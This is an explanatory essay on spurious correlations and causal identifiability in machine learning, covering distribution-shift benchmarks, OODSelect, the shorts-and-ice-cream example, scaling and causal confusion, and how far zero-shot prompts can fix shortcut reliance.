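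By this standard, most of the datasets they examined in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, are misspecified. Coloured MNIST passes by construction, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test set. Waterbirds is similar, since its test set removes the link between bird and background. Among natural datasets, Camelyon17 at least shows no clear linear relation between accuracy in familiar and new settings. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team found spurious correlations in CivilComments, a collection of public comments on news sites. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest finding more suitable datasets by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

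Stanford HAI also describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. If the patients at a second hospital have tubes too, the model will do well there, and a model that relies more on the tube may do even better. But the model would fail on undiagnosed patients, who don't have tubes yet and need the diagnosis most.

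*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related explanation of why the benchmarks disagree. In Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, which favours specialised methods. The shifts in DomainBed-style collections are subtle and involve many dimensions. Even on a version of Coloured MNIST, IRM's advantage over standard training in the new setting shrank from 3 points with 500 training examples (72.0% against 69.0%) to 1 point with 2,000 (91.0% against 90.0%).

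The argument about misspecified benchmarks is convincing about DomainBed, whose own paper had already made half of it. But the argument can become circular. If a benchmark counts as well specified only when higher accuracy on familiar data stops improving accuracy in new settings, standard training is bound to look bad on the benchmarks that remain. The conditions identify which tests could reveal a shortcut, but not how often a deployed model will meet such a shift. Wrong labels can also break the line relating familiar accuracy to accuracy in new settings, so a missing line doesn't prove there is a shortcut. A benchmark needs some independent evidence of one, such as the chest tube.

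Some causal structures need no special method, because standard training on several domains already finds the stable features. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) separates these from the other causal graphs in the literature. Nastl and Hardt cite this work as a promising sign for causal methods on images, including the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita.

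### Subsets where better models do worse

Spurious correlations may seem harmless on a benchmark only because its average mixes different kinds of examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches for subsets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

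They trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models on each dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. The method gives example $j$ a weight $q_j$ between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to find the weights that minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(q)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j q_j\Big)^2$$

The correlation is between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the chosen examples, both on the rescaled axis. The second term keeps the subset's size close to $S$. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

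| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On all the X-rays together, the correlation was 0.86. On the selected 77%, it was −0.60.

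A search like this could produce a negative correlation by chance. Even if success on each example were unrelated to how good a model was, some examples would happen to favour the weaker models, and average accuracy across thousands of those examples would show a strong negative correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the subset with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another, in which the same chance patterns would not recur. The negative correlation also held when the two groups had different architectures, although its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

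These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't explain why the better models fail, because the new models were tested on the *same* examples, including any with wrong labels. On a mislabelled image in a two-class task, an answer is marked correct only if it is wrong, so a model whose true accuracy is 90% scores 10% on such images and one whose true accuracy is 70% scores 30%. If more than half the labels in a subset were wrong, the line would slope downwards even if the models used no shortcut. For the X-rays, that would take over 27,500 wrong labels, or 38% of the test set, which is hard to believe, but a small subset would need far fewer.

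Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give another argument against label noise as the explanation. The correlation is near zero on the examples that models most often misclassify, so they conclude that general difficulty can't explain the negative correlation. This control is weaker than it seems, because images that nearly every model gets wrong can't be used to tell good models from bad ones.

The best evidence for shortcuts would be a description of the failing cases that also holds for new images. Some results suggest possible descriptions. Models that were better overall did worse on X-rays of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out showed centred bobcats in daylight. For ordinary photographs, however, descriptions written by AI models were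 inconsistent. Finding a pattern in half the images and testing it on the other half would show whether the subset reflects something general.

### What carries over to zero-shot models

Most of these studies trained classifiers for the task, so their results don't transfer directly to CLIP. Nastl and Hardt's causal features also differ from core features. When the label causes the features, a rule that kept only causes of the label would discard a bird's bill along with the water. Their finding that effects of the label can improve predictions supports using the bill, but doesn't show whether to use the water.

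The arithmetic of the small example also applies to zero-shot models, because it holds for any feature whose link to the label may weaken. But a zero-shot model's training value of $s$ comes from the web, and the user doesn't know it. The user usually doesn't know the value of $s$ in their own photographs either, but could estimate it by labelling a sample of them.

It is also unclear what counts as a new setting for a model trained on the web. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on a small-image benchmark and a close reproduction of it, and found them slightly above the line for ordinary models. But the line assumes that one test set is more familiar to the model than the other, and for CLIP neither was. The same doubt applies to newer methods that start from web-trained models. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) examines whether their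 gains on benchmarks come from better methods or from stronger pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch or starting from a model pretrained without labels, and testing on several domains.

ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to a zero-shot model's worst-group accuracy, as it was on UrbanCars. In OODSelect, however, when Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran zero-shot models on the subsets they had selected, the models that did better on the original data also did better on the subsets, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every image dataset tested. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may be new to a zero-shot model, or both may have been in its training data. The subsets also came from the mistakes of classifiers trained on particular hospitals and camera sites, and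 there is no reason to expect a model that never learned those classifiers' shortcuts to fail on the same images. A search for CLIP's weaknesses would have to start from CLIP's own mistakes, which would bring back the selection problem of CounterAnimal.

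## What cannot be learned from observed data alone

A feature is safe to use if its relation to the label will hold in the new setting. A large pooled dataset often can't show whether it will, because different causal processes can produce exactly the same data.

### Two stories about shorts and ice cream

Suppose that people wear shorts half the time and buy ice cream half the time, and that the two agree on 80% of days.

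| | Ice cream | No ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Shorts | 40% | 10% |
| No shorts | 10% | 40% |

One possible explanation is that wearing shorts causes people to buy ice cream. Under this explanation, a person buys ice cream with 80% probability when wearing shorts and 20% when wearing trousers, so if a law made everyone wear shorts, people would buy ice cream on 80% of days.

In the other story, the sun shines on half of all days and causes both. Each habit matches the weather with probability $m$, independently of the other. The habits agree when both match the weather or neither does, so

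$$m^2+(1-m)^2=0.8,\qquad m\approx 0.887$$

This gives the same table. But shorts don't change the weather, so the law would leave sales at 50% of days.

Other causal explanations also fit the table. The law changes nothing on days when people would have worn shorts anyway, which include the 40% of all days with both shorts and ice cream. On another 50% of days, people don't wear shorts, and nobody has observed whether they would buy ice cream if they did. Under the law, people could therefore buy ice cream on anywhere from 40% to 90% of days. Recording a billion more days would make the table's four percentages more precise without narrowing that range.

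A more powerful model doesn't help either. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, built networks flexible enough to represent any causal model in a broad class, including the result of every intervention. They proved that for almost every such causal model, a network can match the observed data perfectly and still be wrong about some intervention. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues from the same limit against the idea that one ideal representation of the world could answer every causal question.

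Some causal effects can still be learned from observation under the theorem. If someone records the weather and knows that it is the only common cause, comparing people in shorts with people in trousers on equally sunny days gives the right answer. Xia and colleagues also provide an algorithm that determines whether the data are enough to compute a given effect, but it requires a causal graph that must be supplied separately.

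### The same tie between shape and colour

A classifier can face this problem even if nobody plans an intervention. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two processes that could produce a set of coloured digits. Each process has two environments of equal size, and the table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
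| Process A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process A: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is the stable feature in process A and colour is the stable one in process B, but the two processes produce identical pooled data. Lin and colleagues proved that, for any such dataset, another process with different invariant features can produce the same data.

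They then trained several methods on both versions and tested them where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments | Accuracy, shape stable | Accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Extra weight on a simple model's mistakes | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environments inferred from the data | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
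| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without environment labels failed badly on one version. Creager and colleagues' method infers environments, but it works only if a standard model relies on the shortcut. People readily assume this about coloured digits because they already know, from outside the dataset, that shape defines a digit.

### The argument that scale leaves models confused

Some AI safety researchers have used this limit to argue that larger models and more data are not enough. They call the problem causal confusion, and their argument has five premises.

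1. Developers build large models mainly by minimising the average prediction error on a fixed collection of data.
2. The collection leaves out some of the causes of what it records.
3. Those hidden causes are more common in some places than in others, which changes how the recorded features relate to each other.
4. Adding data from more places doesn't solve this unless the data show which place each example came from, or the mix of places matches the one where people will use the model.
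5. People use the finished models to make decisions, and a decision changes the world instead of just observing it.

A model trained this way may therefore be unable to distinguish causes from correlations, however large it is, and may fail when conditions change or when it has to act.

The sunshine story illustrates premises 3 and 4. People in shorts buy ice cream 47% of the time in a town where the sun shines on 10% of days, and 88% of the time in a town where it shines on 90% of days. Pooling equal amounts of data from both towns gives 80%, which is wrong for both. A shop that relied on premise 5 would hand out free shorts, hoping to sell more ice cream.

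Premise 2 is the most open to doubt, because a large model may be able to infer a hidden cause from other evidence. If sunscreen and sunglasses also appear in the data, the model can estimate how sunny it was. A photograph of someone in shorts may show the sun itself.

The premise also fits some image tasks much better than others. A clear photograph of a gull shows everything the model needs to identify the bird. If the model still relies on the water, it does so because of how it learned, and more varied data could fix that. In a chest X-ray, early pneumonia may be too faint for anyone to be sure, so the metal token keeps improving predictions however well the model learns.

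Premise 5 hardly applies to a zero-shot classifier, which only sorts pictures. The changes in premise 3 do affect it.

### Whether compression favours the true structure

One reply is that predicting a large amount of varied data well requires a compact description of it, and that the true causes usually give the most compact one. Suppose sunshine affects ten habits in 1,000 towns. A model that stores how often each pair of habits agrees needs 45 numbers per town, or 45,000. A model that represents sunshine needs only one number per town and one per habit, or 1,010. As the data grow, training should more strongly favor representing sunshine.

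This is plausible when one cause has many visible effects. With only shorts and ice cream, compression favours the wrong answer, because a direct link between the two is simpler than a link through an unrecorded third variable. Compression also can't determine the direction of causation, since "ice cream causes shorts" takes exactly as many numbers to describe as "shorts cause ice cream".

Planetary orbits are a good test because one short law explains them all. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on orbits predicted them very accurately but showed little sign of having learned Newton's mechanics when applied to related tasks. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *From Kepler to Newton*. The model, about the size of GPT-2, was trained on 20 billion tokens (units of data). It treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols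 and learned only roughly which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, so it couldn't reliably compute the distances that gravity depends on. In their own tests, more data helped at first but with diminishing returns, and larger embeddings hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues got a different result by making three changes to the design: they gave the model continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back it could look. When the model could look far back, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, but when it could see only the recent past, it represented the forces acting on the planet, as Newton did.

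Both solutions predict an undisturbed orbit, so data on such orbits don't favour Newton's. The difference would matter if something pushed the planet off course. These experiments are evidence against the idea that accurate prediction automatically leads to the true mechanism. But they used small models trained only on orbits, while web data are far more varied and include physics textbooks.

### Experiments described in words

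Another reply is that web text is not purely observational. Like those textbooks, much of the web describes experiments, their results and the reasons for them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational just because someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

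Researchers trained a model to imitate an expert who experimented on five variables and then used the results to raise one of them. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was an important cause of E, and the model had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than rules based on correlations did. The model had learned a method for finding causes by training on data it had no part in collecting, but it still had to intervene during the test because observing the variables was not enough.

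Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is closer to the problem of shortcuts. In training, the correct object was always the only one of its colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't indicate which property mattered. The researchers also trained the models to predict short explanations of the correct choice. In a test that separated the properties, models trained on explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

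The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Given four worked examples, it could apply the experimental strategy to a property that had never been the right one in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These problems are small and artificial, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, but they are good evidence that a passive learner isn't limited to correlations when its data include reported experiments. Such reports help language models more than CLIP, because CLIP learns from captions, which describe what is in a picture but rarely explain why the bird is a gull. A chat model may have been trained on a field guide that distinguishes two species by the bill and still rely on the beach when it classifies a photograph, since recalling a fact and using it to recognise a bird are different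 skills.

### Models that act

The argument also assumes that models learn from fixed data, but many now learn partly by acting, such as by running programs and using tools, and seeing the results. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* draws a hopeful conclusion from causal confusion. It suggests that developers may have been wrong to scale the prediction of a static dataset, because models need to predict the consequences of their actions. *IPR 1 Interactive Physical Reasoner* (2026) similarly assumes that experience of many interactive worlds would teach an agent physical and causal mechanisms that carry over to new ones.

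An experiment can distinguish between two stories that fit the observed data equally well, which more observation can't do. If a model could require shorts on 100 randomly chosen days, we would expect ice cream on about 80 of them under one story and about 50 under the other. The standard error is at most 5 days, so the experiment would almost certainly show which story is right.

But acting teaches an agent only about things it can change. Running programs, for example, teaches it nothing about gulls. If it edited a photograph and ran a classifier again, it would learn what the classifier uses but not what defines a gull. Further training in a new setting may not remove spurious correlations either, because a model that only learns to predict there may replace the old shortcut with one specific to that setting.

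### Causal confusion in game-playing models

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) reports that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion. The models were trained to play 3D video games by imitating more than 8,300 hours of human play. They predict the next key presses and mouse movements from the screen images and the player's past actions. Because players hold keys down for many frames, a model can predict well by repeating the last action and ignoring the screen.

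Yue and colleagues first studied this in a toy driving task. The model can detect an obstacle and a brake light, which shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. A good driver brakes only for the obstacle, but the light is usually on at the same time. They measured causal understanding by the score

$$c=\ln p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, light off})-\ln p(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light on})$$

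A model that brakes with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in these two cases scores about 4.6, while one that follows the light gets a negative score. Deeper networks were faster at learning to follow the obstacle. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the task.

Real games don't come with a list of causes, so the researchers used a different measure for the large models:

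1. Take a recorded sequence of images $o$ and actions $a$, and compute the model's predictions for the next action.
2. Replace some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, giving $\tilde o$, and leave the past actions unchanged.
3. Measure how much the predictions change, and add up the changes over many sequences.

$$\text{score}=\sum\text{KL}\big(f(o,a)\,\|\,f(\tilde o,a)\big)$$

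The KL divergence is zero if the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model gives a key press a probability of 90%. If swapping the images lowers this to 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability falls only to 88%, the divergence is 0.002, and the model is mostly copying past actions.

The researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset of about 30 million frames.

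The score measures how much a model depends on the screen, which is what matters if the shortcut is to copy past actions. But the model may still use the wrong part of the screen. For example, a model that brakes for a billboard that always stands near obstacles could score as well as one that brakes for the obstacles. An image classifier's shortcuts are in the image, so the score wouldn't detect them. The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model.

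The toy task also differs from the ice cream example because its training data is enough to identify the cause. The obstacle predicts braking perfectly, while the brake light is wrong whenever an obstacle has just appeared or gone, so a model predicts better by using the obstacle. This study supports the claim that scale can help a model find an answer that is in the data. When two causal explanations fit the data equally well, scale can't determine which is correct.

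### What can break the tie

**Marked environments.** Records from towns with different amounts of sunshine would separate the two ice cream stories if shorts had the same effect everywhere. People in shorts would buy ice cream equally often in every town if shorts were the cause, but not if sunshine were. Lin and colleagues note that information such as time and place is often cheap to collect. Their method uses it to search for a helpful division:

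$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

The function $\rho$ divides the examples into $K$ environments using only the extra information, such as the date. $R$ is the average loss on all the data, and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. The method looks for the division in which separate classifiers $\omega_k$ improve most on the shared classifier $\omega$. It then learns features $\Phi$ that make this improvement small. For a web dataset, dates and websites are easy to store. It is much harder to find information that separates the stable features from the unstable ones for every task, and possibly to find the great many environments that IRM requires.

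**Interventions.** Experiments on the world give the clearest answers. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) describes interventional data as much richer than observational data. But nobody can change where the gulls were in 400 million existing photographs. Staging new photographs is feasible for a few important classes, such as products in a warehouse, but not for everything on the web.

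**Edited pairs.** Editing software can put the same gull in front of a lake in one image and a forest in another. If one edit takes a second on one processor, editing 400 million images once would take less than five days on 1,000 processors, which a large developer could afford. Deciding what to change is harder, since each edit only tests the feature it alters, and so is checking that the edits leave the bird unchanged.

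People can indicate what matters in an image by outlining the object, labeling the background or explaining what defines the class. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 1.1 million hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work, to do this for 400 million images. Describing each class once takes far less time, and a language model can draft the descriptions from what people have already written. But people can only label a spurious feature they have noticed. For that reason, Lin and colleagues call such labels costly or even impossible to obtain.

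### How much a prompt settles

A zero-shot user's prompt is a human statement of this kind because it specifies the model's task. For a picture of a gull in a forest, the prompts "a gull" and "a woodpecker" make the bird the core feature, while "a forest" and "a beach" make the scenery the core feature. No amount of image data would have let the model learn which of these the user wanted.

The prompt gives much less help with which evidence to use. Someone might try adding "whatever the background" to both class prompts. Suppose, as a simplification, that this adds the same vector $r$ to both text embeddings. The direction that decides between the classes is then

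$$\big(\phi_T(t_{\text{water}})+r\big)-\big(\phi_T(t_{\text{land}})+r\big)=\phi_T(t_{\text{water}})-\phi_T(t_{\text{land}})$$

The addition cancels out, and CLIP's image encoder never receives the instruction. Real text encoders don't simply add phrases together, so the words would have some effect, but there is no reason to expect it to be the one the user asked for.

Prompts that describe the class more precisely are more likely to reduce the model's reliance on the background, and species names did seem to help on Waterbirds. But the text encoder learned what "gull" means from the same captions and pictures that link gulls to the sea, so a prompt containing the name can still favor images with a sea background.

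A model that processes the instruction together with the image can do more. In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, the player had to press three red buttons to open a door. Without text, the models never pressed all three, but the instruction "press the red button" raised their success rate substantially. A chat model could similarly follow "judge only by the bird" if it can identify which parts of its evidence come from the bird.
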